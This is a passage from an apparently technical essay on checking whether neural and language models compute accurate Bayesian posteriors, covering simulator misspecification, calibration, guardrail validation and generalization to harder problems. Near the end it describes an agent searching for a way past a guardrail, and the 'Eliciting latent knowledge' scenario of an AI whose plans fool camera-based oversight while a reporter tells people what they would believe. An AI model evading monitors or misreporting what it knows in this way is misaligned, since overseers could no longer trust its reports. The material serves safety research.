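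*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison using a model of quick decisions. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and the reaction times depend on five hidden quantities, such as the speed of gathering. The researchers simulated 100 datasets for each condition, and in three of the conditions they replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses or both. They used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the difference between a network's posterior and one from the sampling program Stan.

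| Reaction times | Median distance from Stan's posterior | Mismatch between real and simulated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

Replacing one reaction time in ten with a fast guess increased the network's error about tenfold. This increase reflects only the second failure. Contaminated data can mislead Stan too, and the increase does not include that error.

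In another of their experiments, a network learned to infer hidden features of handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. Its typical error was 0.11 on those digits and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the digits 5 to 9, which were absent from training.

This problem is hard to avoid when comparing rival theories. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that when several models are proposed to explain the same data, at least some are wrong. A network trained on simulations from a wrong theory may have to process data that the theory would almost never produce. Self-consistency training helps when the likelihood is known, because it moves the network's estimates back toward the exact posterior. In the factory example, though, that would restore an answer of 0.31, not 0.18.

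### Looking for data the simulator would not produce

An examiner can sometimes tell that the simulator is wrong without knowing any hidden states. The factory simulator produces alarms for 26% of machines, while the real rate is 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 44%. If the simulator were right, we would expect 26 alarms in a log of 100 machines, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 44 alarms would be strong evidence of a mismatch.

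Schmitt and colleagues extend this idea to complicated data. A neural network compresses each dataset into a few summary numbers, and an extra term in training makes the summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard bell curve. The test measures how far the summaries of real datasets are from those of simulated ones. They set the threshold with further simulations so that a correct simulator would fail only 5% of the time.

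Schmitt and colleagues tried the test on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. To see what it could detect, they generated data from three altered versions of the model, each of which left out one feature: government interventions, the way cases were reported, or a "carrier" stage of infection. With five time series, the test detected all three alterations almost every time. With one, it detected them 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time, respectively. The real German data passed the test, and they concluded that the model was well specified for March and most of April 2020. I think that conclusion is too strong, because there was only one real series. If the epidemic had followed the version without carriers, the test would have missed the mismatch 37% of the time.

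A test like this can also miss a mismatch that does little harm. In a problem with two hidden averages, the test missed a wrong noise level when the network kept only two summary numbers, but the estimates were hardly worse. With four summary numbers, the test detected the error and the estimates got worse, because the network was using information that the mismatch had distorted.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a similar test to decide when to correct a network's answer, and finds that contamination too small to cross the test's threshold goes uncorrected.

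Posterior predictive checks are another common tool, as *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) notes. The examiner draws hidden values from the model's posterior, simulates new data from them, and looks for differences from the real data. Schmitt and colleagues call this an indirect measure because it relies on a posterior that may be wrong. If the check fails, the examiner still has to find out whether the simulator or the network caused the failure.

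We also can't tell from a mismatch alone how to fix the simulator. We would see an alarm rate of 44% if the false-alarm rate were 0.4, or if the stated alarm rates were right but 40% of machines were faulty. The correct probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.18 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

### Training that tolerates a mismatch

Some methods use unlabeled real data to make a network less sensitive to the simulator's faults. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) penalizes summary numbers that differ between the real and simulated data. In the problem with 100 readings, this would discourage the network from using the standard deviation, which it doesn't need. The drawback is that the standard deviation also showed that something was wrong. Huang and colleagues report robust results when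 the model is wrong, including on real radio measurements, and accurate results when it is right.

Other methods model the mismatch explicitly. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) found that its robust method performed well on a range of artificial mismatches, while ordinary training gave misleading and erratic posteriors. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) trains a model of the gap between simulation and reality on many unlabeled observations, and reports better results than earlier methods on several measures.

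These methods can correct for noise or distortion that shows up in the data, but they cannot show whether 0.18 or 0.73 is right for the factory without an assumption about where the extra alarms come from.

### Errors that leave the observables unchanged

Some errors don't show up in the data at all. Suppose the alarm really sounds for 44% of faulty machines and 24% of working ones. The overall alarm rate is

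0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.24 = 0.26,

exactly as the simulator predicts. But the probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.044/0.26 ≈ 0.17 instead of 0.31. If the log records one test per machine, it has the same probability under both sets of rates.

Tests for unusual data, posterior predictive checks and robust training all fail here because they compare real observables with simulated ones, and the two do not differ. No method can detect an error of this kind without outside information.

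*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual definition of misspecification can miss this problem. Statisticians often call a model well specified if some hidden value makes it reproduce the data. But a model can meet that condition and still give a biased estimate of a quantity with a real physical meaning. For example, if a thermometer on a bearing reads two degrees too high and the simulator doesn't include the error, the simulator can reproduce the readings perfectly with a bearing temperature two degrees above the true one.

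### Correction with real labeled cases

The simplest way to get outside information is to find the answers to a few real cases. If the true rate is 0.18 and the engineer opens 50 randomly chosen machines whose alarms have sounded, about 9 will be faulty. The standard error is about 0.05, so this sample would cast serious doubt on 0.31. This check works whether or not the error changed the overall alarm rate.

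For complicated data, a few labeled cases are not enough to train a network from scratch, but they may be enough to correct one trained on simulations. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, do this with a method called RoPE. It uses the labeled cases to learn which simulated observations x correspond to a real observation y, and then averages the simulated posteriors:

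p(θ | y) = ∫ p(θ | x) p(x | y) dx.

In the factory, this means treating about 55% of real alarms as simulated alarms and the rest as simulated silences, which gives 0.55 × 0.31 + 0.45 × 0.03 ≈ 0.18. Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four synthetic tasks and two real problems with known answers, and it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

The formula assumes that once we know x, the real observation y gives no further information about θ. Ruhlmann and colleagues give a case where this is false because the simulator leaves out a hidden quantity that affects the real data. Their method avoids the assumption by using the labeled cases to learn how to move draws from the simulated posterior toward the true one. They report consistent improvements on synthetic and real data. A wrong prior can also make the averaging fail. If 40% of machines are faulty, the correct answer after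 an alarm is 0.73, but an average of 0.31 and 0.03 is at most 0.31.

RoPE also needs a batch of new cases at once. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) removes this requirement but still needs a small labeled set. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies a related correction to particle physics, where researchers have suitable control data.

Often nobody has labels, which is why people wanted to infer the hidden values. In *MA-SBI*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) try to use written side information instead, such as the instructions given to people in an experiment. Their method learns from the text how far to shift each observation before it enters the network. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the possible improvement is at most a constant times the mutual information between the text and the error. Mutual information measures how much the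 text reveals about the error, so under these assumptions unrelated text can't help.

On a decision-making task like Schmitt and colleagues', the text-based method closed 101% of the gap between an ordinary network and one that knew the right correction. RoPE closed 80%, even though it had labeled cases. In a simulated epidemic with weekend reporting delays, RoPE did much better. To learn the shift directly, the text-based method needs the simulator's output for the same inputs that produced each real observation, which is a demanding requirement. The benchmarks supplied these pairs by design. A variant for real data greatly improved predictions of COVID-19 records, but those records are observable, so the improvement doesn't show that the hidden values were right.

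### Harmless drugs as a test

Medical researchers can get known answers to causal questions without running a new experiment for each one. When they look for side effects in health records, they can't see directly whether a drug caused an injury, but they often have good independent grounds to believe that a particular drug does not cause a particular injury. They call such a pair a negative control. If an analysis keeps finding that the drugs in these pairs cause the injuries, at least one of its assumptions must be wrong.

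Suppose a study finds that patients on a new drug have 1.5 times the usual risk of an injury. Researchers use a logarithmic scale for such ratios, on which this estimate is 0.41 with a standard error of 0.15. If chance were the only source of error, a drug with no effect would give an estimate at least this far from zero about 0.7% of the time.

Now suppose the researchers run the same analysis on 50 negative controls, for which the correct answer is zero. The estimates average 0.10, and after allowing for chance, they vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. The new drug's estimate is then

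(0.41 − 0.10) / √(0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.1

standard deviations from what the analysis typically finds for a harmless drug. A result at least this extreme would occur about 30% of the time with no effect. This adjustment is called empirical calibration, and it captures systematic errors that no amount of additional patients would remove.

An examiner could use the same controls to test a model's probabilities. Suppose the model receives the records for 50 harmless pairs and 50 known side effects, with the drugs' names hidden so it can't recall the answers, and it gives 20 of the harmless pairs a probability above 0.9. Even if it also gives all 50 real side effects a probability above 0.9, 20 of those 70 claims (29%) are false. A calibrated model would be wrong on no more than about 10% of such claims.

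The weakness is that the controls have to be subject to the same errors as the question of interest. For example, doctors may give a new drug to sicker patients than they would give an old one. Controls drawn from old drugs would then understate the bias in the study of the new one.

### Two imperfect tests

Doctors also have to judge diagnostic tests for diseases that no test can identify with certainty. They can't count a test's errors directly because they don't know which patients are ill. They can try to estimate the errors with latent-class analysis, which uses how often several imperfect tests agree.

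With one alarm per machine, the log gives only one frequency, so it couldn't distinguish the two sets of alarm rates. With two different alarms per machine, there are four possible results. Their frequencies add up to 1, so the log provides three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, namely the fault rate and each alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

The Hui–Walter model gets around this by adding a second population with a different rate of illness. Suppose the fault rate is 0.10 in one factory and 0.50 in another, and both alarms have hit rates of 0.8 and false-alarm rates of 0.2 in both places:

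| | Both alarms sound | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Second factory | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

There are now six independent frequencies and six unknowns. An engineer who has never opened a machine can recover all six unknowns from a long enough log, except that the labels "faulty" and "working" might be swapped. The engineer can tell which label is which by assuming that the alarms are more likely to sound for faulty machines.

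The method assumes that the alarms have the same error rates in both factories and that, among machines in the same state, they err independently. Suppose both alarms are wired to a single sensor, so they always agree. They sound for 26% of machines in the first factory and 50% in the second. Under the method's assumptions, the only solution that fits this log, apart from the swapped one, is that both alarms are perfect and the fault rates are 0.26 and 0.50. The engineer would conclude that every machine with an alarm is faulty, although the true probability in the first factory is 0.31.

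The engineer has to know about the wiring to catch the mistake. Data from a third factory would not reveal it, because two perfect alarms would agree there too. The same danger applies to a panel of language models that learned from the same text.

### Which questions get answered

Even real cases with known answers can mislead if they differ from the cases that never get an answer. For example, if a factory's stated rates are right, 31% of machines with alarms are faulty. Mechanics might open 90% of these faulty machines, which tend to break down, but only 20% of the working ones.

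| Machines with alarms | Faulty | Working | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 260 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Opened | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| Never opened | 8 | 144 | 5% |

Someone who scored the model on the opened machines would conclude that 0.31 was far too low. If they used those machines to correct the model, it would learn to report 0.67 after an alarm, and its answers for the whole factory would get worse.

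This bias would not arise if the mechanics chose machines using only information the model also had, such as which alarms sounded, but here their choice depends on the hidden fault itself. Dividing each count by the chance that such a machine gets opened would correct the bias, since 72/0.9 = 80 and 36/0.2 = 180. But learning those chances requires knowing how many faulty machines were never opened. Opening a random sample of machines avoids the problem, and even a small random sample is more useful than a large collection of breakdowns.

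Most causal theories cannot be randomly sampled for testing. Researchers tend to settle those they can test affordably and ethically, and large effects are easier to establish than small ones. A model may therefore be more or less accurate on settled theories than on the rest. An examiner can partly guard against this by choosing questions before anyone knows which will be answered, recording the model's probabilities, and paying for a random subset of the feasible experiments. This removes the selection among feasible experiments, but the record still omits theories that no experiment can test.

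## Whether accuracy on solvable problems carries over to unsolvable ones

Tests against exact posteriors also have a selection problem, because they can include only cases whose posterior someone can calculate. The usual argument for trusting a model on other cases is that it probably matches the exact posterior there too, since it does so wherever we can check.

Suppose a program returns the exact posterior for problems with up to 20 hidden yes-or-no facts by adding up every combination, but ignores the links between the facts when there are more. An examiner who checks only problems with up to 20 facts will find no errors, but the program's answers to larger problems could be badly wrong. A network trained on small problems might similarly learn a method that works only on small problems.

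### What a clean test can establish

Suppose an examiner counts an answer as a failure if it is more than 0.02 from the exact posterior. The examiner draws 3,000 questions independently from some distribution, and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If there are no failures in 3,000 questions, the examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For n questions with no failures, the bound is about 3/n. Five failures in 3,000 questions would raise the bound to about 0.35%.

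The bound applies only to the distribution that the test questions came from. Write T(q) for the probability of question q in the test and D(q) for its probability in deployment. If no question is more than 50 times as likely in deployment as in the test, then

failure rate in deployment = Σ D(q) ≤ 50 × Σ T(q) ≤ 50 × 0.001 = 0.05,

where both sums run over the questions the model gets wrong. Getting back to a bound of 0.1% would take 150,000 questions without a failure.

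The test can never contain questions whose posterior nobody can calculate. If a fifth of the questions in deployment are of this kind, the model might fail all of them, and the bound on its failure rate rises to 25%. If every question in deployment is of this kind, the test provides no bound.

The questions also have to be independent. An examiner might write 3,000 questions by putting different numbers into 100 templates. If a model that fails one version of a template tends to fail them all, the test gives only about as much evidence as 100 independent questions, and the bound is about 3%.

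As in the exploding-bandit experiment, a model can have a low overall failure rate and still fail on dangerous actions. If one question in 1,000 is about a dangerous action, a model that gets only those questions wrong has a failure rate of 0.1%, so the examiner needs a separate sample of dangerous cases. Bengio and colleagues similarly require their Predictor's training objective to give at least a set share of its weight to the questions about harm that the guardrail will use.

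An agent that searches for a way past a guardrail makes failures much more common. If it tries 100 dangerous actions, and the guardrail has an independent 0.1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. With 1,000 actions, it is about 63%.

### The assumption behind epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues' argument about accuracy has to cover questions whose posterior nobody can calculate. It concerns the gap between the Predictor's reported probability, Q, and the posterior, P_n. The Predictor fails to be cautious at level ρ if Q is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while P_n is more than ρ away from that same value. For example, at ρ = 0.1, reporting a 0.04 chance of harm is a failure if the posterior is 0.12. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ between 0 and 1, the probability of such a failure on a deployment query approaches zero as training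 continues.

This rules out unjustified confidence but doesn't require useful answers, because a Predictor that reports 0.5 for everything never fails. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require an accurate Predictor to approach the posterior.

They prove that their Predictor becomes cautious by assuming that it converges to the posterior on deployment queries. More precisely, they assume that there is an error margin δ, shrinking to zero as training continues, such that the probability of an error larger than δ on a deployment query also shrinks to zero. The proof takes three steps:

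1. Whenever the Predictor fails at level ρ, its report is more than ρ/2 from the posterior.
2. After enough training, δ is smaller than ρ/2, so every such failure is an error larger than δ.
3. By assumption, errors larger than δ become vanishingly rare, so the failures do too.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. It assumes that the Predictor gets close to the posterior on almost every deployment query, and those queries include ones that nobody can check. A Predictor that does this will seldom be confident where the posterior is not.

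The assumption also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. It could be true of a Predictor whose typical error falls below 0.02 after a week of training, and of one that would need a million years. For a Predictor with a fixed amount of training, Bengio and colleagues define a version of caution that fails with probability at most ε. An examiner can estimate ε by testing, but only for the kinds of deployment query that have a computable posterior.

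Bengio and colleagues have reason to expect convergence because they require a training objective that is zero only when the Predictor matches P_n on every query, including the intractable ones. They say in discussing their safety theorem that this turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem.

In practice, training stops before the objective reaches zero, and the remaining error could fall on any of the queries. Suppose the objective is the average squared error over training queries, and training brings it down to 0.0001. An error of 0.05 has a square of 0.0025, so up to 4% of training queries could have errors that large. If those queries are ten times as likely in deployment, up to 40% of deployment queries could have errors that large.

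Validation therefore has to provide evidence for the convergence assumption and estimate the error margin, δ, at the point where training stopped. The guardrail can treat the posterior as inside an interval only if the reported probability is at least δ inside it. The probability of an error larger than δ is β.

If the largest error on 3,000 independent test questions is 0.02, the examiner can set the error bound δ to 0.02 and the probability of exceeding it, β, to about 0.001, with 95% confidence. This assumes that deployment questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. If some questions can be 50 times as likely in deployment as in the test, β rises to 0.05.

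For rare harms, a margin of 0.02 is too coarse, because the guardrail compares log-odds. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.001 if the system says nothing and 0.004 if it answers, an increase of 1.39 in log-odds. A Predictor that reports 0.001 in both cases has an error of only 0.003, but the guardrail detects no increase. An examiner validating the guardrail should measure errors in log-odds too.

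Bengio and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training, much as an established theory can fail when an experiment tests it under new conditions. They describe their accuracy guarantees as asymptotic, meaning that the guarantees hold with enough data and computation, and they recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. They list empirical tests of epistemic caution as future work.

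Another proposal is to build an estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the guardrail could be stricter where the error is likely to be large. But if the estimator learns from cases with known errors, it will have the same difficulty as the Predictor with unsolvable problems.

### Why no method is likely to work on every problem

Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that the convergence assumption could be justified by proving some practical method accurate on every problem. The overview page *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists two results about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is too.

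A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here "fast" means the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

To see why approximation doesn't help, imagine a machine with 300 hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a 0.5 chance of a fault. If the machine is faulty, the alarm sounds only when the switches satisfy every rule on a long list, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". If it is working, the alarm sounds only when all 300 switches are on. The alarm sounds. If s of the 2³⁰⁰ possible settings satisfy the list, the likelihood is s/2³⁰⁰ for a fault and 1/2³⁰⁰ for a working machine, so

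P(fault | alarm) = s / (s + 1).

The posterior is 0 if no setting of the switches satisfies every rule in the list, and at least 0.5 if any setting does. A method that always got within 0.2 of the posterior could therefore be used to determine whether all the rules can be satisfied at once, which is an NP-hard problem. A neural network that answers quickly almost certainly can't do this for every list, however well it did on lists for 20 switches.

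These results are about the worst case, and many large problems are easy. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that exact methods take less than exponential time for some types of network. Suppose 300 machines stand in a line, each with its own alarm, and each machine's state depends directly only on the one before it. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, but a program can compute the exact posterior for the last machine without adding them all up. It works along the line, updating just two numbers at each step, one for "the current machine is faulty" and one for "it is working". This takes fewer than 2,000 multiplications.

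So worst-case hardness doesn't prevent a model from doing well on structured problems. But structure is also what lets an examiner check large problems:

| | Few hidden facts | Many hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple links, such as a line | The examiner can add up every combination | The examiner can work along the line |
| Tangled links | The examiner can add up every combination | There is usually no practical way to get the exact answer |

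A model could pass every test an examiner can set by learning one method for small problems and another for problems whose unknowns are linked in simple ways. It could still have no method for large problems whose unknowns are linked in complicated ways, and disputed causal theories often involve many interacting unknowns.

### Larger problems and new kinds of problem

A network's design can limit the size of problem it handles. *From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that infer hidden quantities from graphs. In a common design called message passing, each point in the graph receives information from its neighbors once per layer, so after five layers it has information only from points up to five steps away.

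Suppose each machine in a line is in the same state as the next with probability c, and each has a 0.5 chance of being faulty before any inspection. A mechanic finds the machine at one end faulty. The probability that a machine d steps away is faulty is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (2c − 1)^d.

A perfectly trained five-layer network gives this answer for machines up to five steps away and outputs 0.5 for the rest. If c is 0.8, the correct answer at ten steps is 0.503, so the network is off by only 0.003. If c is 0.99, the correct answer is 0.91, and the network is off by 0.41. Tests on lines of up to six machines would show no errors in either case.

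Transformers don't have this limit, because each layer can combine information from the whole graph. Jedhoff and colleagues warn more generally that the training simulations must cover the sizes and densities of graphs that occur in practice, or the network's posteriors will be systematically biased and poorly calibrated on real data.

*Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) tests how well a network infers causal graphs larger than those it trained on. The researchers trained three transformer-like networks on simulated data, one each for linear equations, nonlinear equations and gene activity. The training problems had between 2 and 50 variables and 200 readings each. Each network takes a dataset and returns a probability for every possible arrow in the graph. Its design guarantees that reordering the variables only reorders its answers, which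 should help it handle larger problems.

As the number of variables increased, the networks got steadily worse at distinguishing true arrows from absent ones, but their performance did not suddenly collapse beyond 50 variables. The table gives F1 scores for the arrows to which a network gave a probability above 50%. The score is 1 if these are exactly the true arrows and 0 if none of them is a true arrow. Each problem had 1,000 readings, half of them from interventions.

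| Test problems | Linear | Nonlinear | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 variables, drawn as in training | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 30 variables, with new types of graph, parameters and noise | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 100 variables, with the same changes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 30 variables, with the same changes, using the network trained on the other type of equation | 0.45 | 0.42 | Not tested |

Using a network trained on the wrong type of equation lowered the score more than increasing the number of variables from 30 to 100 did. An examiner who varied only problem size would have missed this larger weakness. The gene network did slightly better on new graphs because they came from real organisms, in which a few genes affect many others. The network was better at finding arrows near those genes.

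Some of the network's drop at 100 variables is due to harder problems. On linear problems, GIES, an older search method that requires no training, also got worse, from 0.74 to 0.64. The network's drop was larger, from 0.82 to 0.60, which suggests that going beyond the problem sizes it was trained on also hurt its performance.

These results don't show how close the networks came to the exact posterior. Lorch and colleagues scored the networks against the true graph, so a lower score could just mean that the data were less conclusive. The networks also give each arrow a separate probability, so they can't represent a posterior in which one arrow depends on another.

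Lorch and colleagues tested calibration only at 30 variables, where it was good. On gene data without interventions, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies averaged only 0.018, even though the F1 score was 0.00. Good calibration at 100 variables would therefore have been weak evidence that the network had found the right graph.

Another experiment suggests that performance on familiar problems gives some information about performance on unfamiliar ones. Lorch and colleagues trained versions of the nonlinear network with different numbers of layers and measured their AUPRC, where 1 is a perfect score.

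| Layers | Problems drawn as in training | New types of graph, parameters and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The versions rank in the same order on both sets of problems, so the familiar problems were a good guide to which version to choose. But nobody could have predicted that version's accuracy of 0.65 on the unfamiliar problems from its 0.97 on the familiar ones alone.

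With interventions included, the linear and nonlinear networks scored only 0.25 and 0.27 on real measurements of 11 proteins. That number is well within their training sizes, so size was again not the main obstacle. Experts dispute the reference graph for those proteins, and the simulators may not match the biology, so it is hard to say how much the networks themselves contributed to the low scores.

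A test of whether a language model's accuracy carries over from easy problems to hard ones would have to compare its probabilities with the exact posteriors as well as count its correct choices. A model that reports 0.99 whenever the posterior is 0.6 could still pick the likelier of two theories 90% of the time on easy problems and 85% on hard ones. The hard problems also have to be hard for the model. Renaming the symbols in the rotation problem left the exact posterior unchanged, but a small transformer that had done well on integers failed on the renamed version.

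### Samplers that cannot reach the posterior

Some networks can't represent the exact posterior on certain problems, so more training would not help. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build an object such as a causal graph one piece at a time. They are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the exact posterior without summing over all graphs. Bengio and colleagues cite a GFlowNet for causal graphs as an early implementation of training toward the posterior.

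A GFlowNet reaches the right probabilities if it satisfies a balance condition at every step, so that the flow of probability into each partly built object matches the flow out. In *When do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?*, Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have paid little attention to whether this works, and examine how violations of balance affect the final probabilities. They argue that violations may be inevitable for some designs. When a GFlowNet uses a graph neural network to choose its steps, the network's ability to tell different kinds of graph apart limits the distributions the GFlowNet can learn.

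A standard message-passing network can't distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six points if the points have no labels. Every point in both shapes has two neighbors, so all the messages are the same. A sampler that relies on this network to choose its next step must treat the two shapes alike, even if the posterior requires different choices.

*Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) proves that a GFlowNet can learn any distribution over trees, which are graphs without loops, if it builds them in a suitable way. It also gives simple cases in which balance is impossible. An examiner who tested only on trees could therefore find excellent agreement with the exact posterior without learning how the model performs on graphs with loops. Trees also tend to be among the easiest graphs for exact inference, so an examiner might well choose them.

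*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) finds that GFlowNets generalize less well as the number of possible states grows. It proposes training several GFlowNets on smaller parts of the problem and using another to combine them, which matched the target distribution better than training a single network.

Silva and colleagues also propose a measure of correctness that is practical to compute even when the full posterior isn't. It compares probabilities within small random subsets of the possible objects. If the prior times the likelihood is 0.003 for one graph and 0.001 for another, a correct sampler must produce the first three times as often as the second, whatever the total over all graphs. Silva and colleagues report that this measure is a better guide to correctness than the usual evaluations. Like importance weighting, it needs an explicit prior and likelihood.

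### A ladder of exact problems

A better test would make the problems harder in stages and require the examiner to predict the model's error at each stage before measuring it.

One suitable family of problems is a long strip of machines, several machines wide, in which each machine's state depends on those of its neighbors. Each machine has its own alarm. To find the exact posterior, a program can work along the strip while keeping track of every combination of states across its width. The work grows in proportion to the strip's length but roughly doubles with each machine added to its width. The examiner can then proceed as follows:

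1. Measure the model's error on strips 5, 10 and 15 machines wide.
2. Predict the error at a width of 20, with a range, and record the prediction.
3. Calculate the exact posteriors at that width, which takes roughly 32 times as much work as at 15, and compare.
4. Predict the error at 25, and continue for as long as the budget lasts.

Suppose the average errors at the first three widths are 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009. If the error grows by half at each stage, we would expect about 0.014 at width 20 and 0.020 at width 25. If it grows linearly, we would expect about 0.011 and 0.014. The measurement at width 20 might be too noisy to distinguish between these, but the one at width 25 should be precise enough.

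At a width of 100, the straight line gives an error of about 0.05, which a cautious guardrail could allow for, but if the error grew by half at each stage, the answers would be worthless long before that width. The examiner has to record predictions before seeing the errors, because anyone can always find a curve that fits them afterwards.

The examiner should make separate predictions for the largest errors and for failures of epistemic caution, since the average error can stay low while dangerous mistakes become more common. The examiner should also record what would count as a failed prediction. If the error at 20 is 0.05, for example, the examiner should conclude that the trend has broken rather than just fit a steeper curve.

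The examiner should also hold back some kinds of problem, so that neither the training nor the predictions draw on them. These might include problems with loops, hidden common causes, new types of equation or renamed symbols. Lorch and colleagues' results suggest that new kinds of problem could reduce accuracy more than larger problems would.

In testing whether accuracy carries over from one kind of problem to another, each kind counts as one observation, however many questions it contains. If the model passes on all 20 kinds drawn at random from a larger collection, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most about 14% of the kinds in that collection. Nobody has a list of all the kinds of question people will ask, so in practice the examiner can't draw a random sample of them.

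The examiner could also include a problem that looks tangled but has a shortcut the examiner knows, so that not every solvable problem in the test looks simple. The examiner could start with a line of 300 machines and describe it through 300 new facts, such as "exactly one of machines 4 and 9 is faulty". If the new facts determine the old ones, the examiner can still calculate the exact posterior by working along the original line. But a model that passed might have found the shortcut, so its success would not show that it could handle a problem without one.

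### Above the last exact problem

Even with a lot of computing power, the program can only solve problems whose widths are far below those of interest. It has to track about a trillion combinations at a width of 40, and would have to track about 10³⁰ at 100.

Simulated cases let the examiner test the model on wider strips, because the simulator records which machines are faulty at any width. If a model's log loss on wide strips is no better than that of a model that ignores half the alarms, something is wrong. But once the strips are too wide, the examiner can't calculate the lowest achievable loss, so a moderate error in the model's probabilities could go unnoticed.

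The examiner can also check whether answers change when the model does more computation. For hard questions, Bengio and colleagues' design includes an Explainer, a network that proposes hidden statements relevant to the question, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages its answer over several sets of them. The examiner can measure how quickly the error falls as the number of sets increases on solvable problems, but can only see whether the answers stop changing on unsolvable ones. The answers could converge to a wrong value if the Explainer never proposes an important statement, just as importance sampling fails when a model never draws from part of the posterior.

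No matter how many of the examiner's predictions succeed, other curves will fit the same errors and then rise sharply at larger widths. A sharp rise is realistic because a network might have a fixed limit, like the five steps in message passing. Studying how the network computes its answers could reveal such a limit. An engineer who knew that information travels only five steps would expect errors beyond that distance, even if every test on short lines had gone well.

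Even if the error grows exactly as predicted, another gap remains because the ladder doesn't test which prior the model uses when none is stated. The examiner states the prior and the alarm rates on every strip, but someone who asks whether a compound is toxic gives the model neither. Bengio and colleagues' P_n has a particular prior over causal models, and the Predictor has to apply it without a reminder. A model could calculate perfectly from stated numbers and still use some other prior for questions in plain language.

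A successful ladder would therefore justify using the predicted error as a margin for similar problems somewhat above the last one checked. For a disputed causal theory, which differs from the strips in size, structure and how people describe it, the prediction has no confidence level. If an error of the predicted size could change a guardrail's decision, the system should abstain, as Bengio and colleagues advise.

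## Whether the model's sentence refers to the intended hidden fact

A model could use the right prior, calculate correctly, and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. Suppose mechanics in the factory check machines with a gauge. A good gauge is always right, but a jammed one shows "working" for every machine, and jamming is unrelated to whether the machine is faulty. An engineer asks a model how likely a machine is to be faulty after an alarm. The model takes "faulty" to mean that a mechanic would find a fault.

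With a working gauge, the exact posterior is 0.31 whether the model's sentence means that the machine is faulty or that a mechanic would find a fault, so the engineer gets the right answer. Now suppose the model is given a power record showing that the gauge is jammed. No mechanic would find a fault, so the model reports 0. That is a faithful posterior and an accurate forecast of what a mechanic would find, but the engineer was asking whether the machine is faulty, and the probability of that is still 0.31.

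More training on machines with good gauges can't correct this, because both meanings give the same probability for every such machine.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made a problem of this kind well known. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, takes a camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

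Some of those plans would keep the diamond safe. Others would let a thief replace it with a fake, and the predicted video could look the same in both cases. But to predict the video correctly when there is a theft, the predictor probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

The obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can label only the cases they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it also answers the harder ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. The human simulator answers with what a person would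 believe after seeing the video and the plan.

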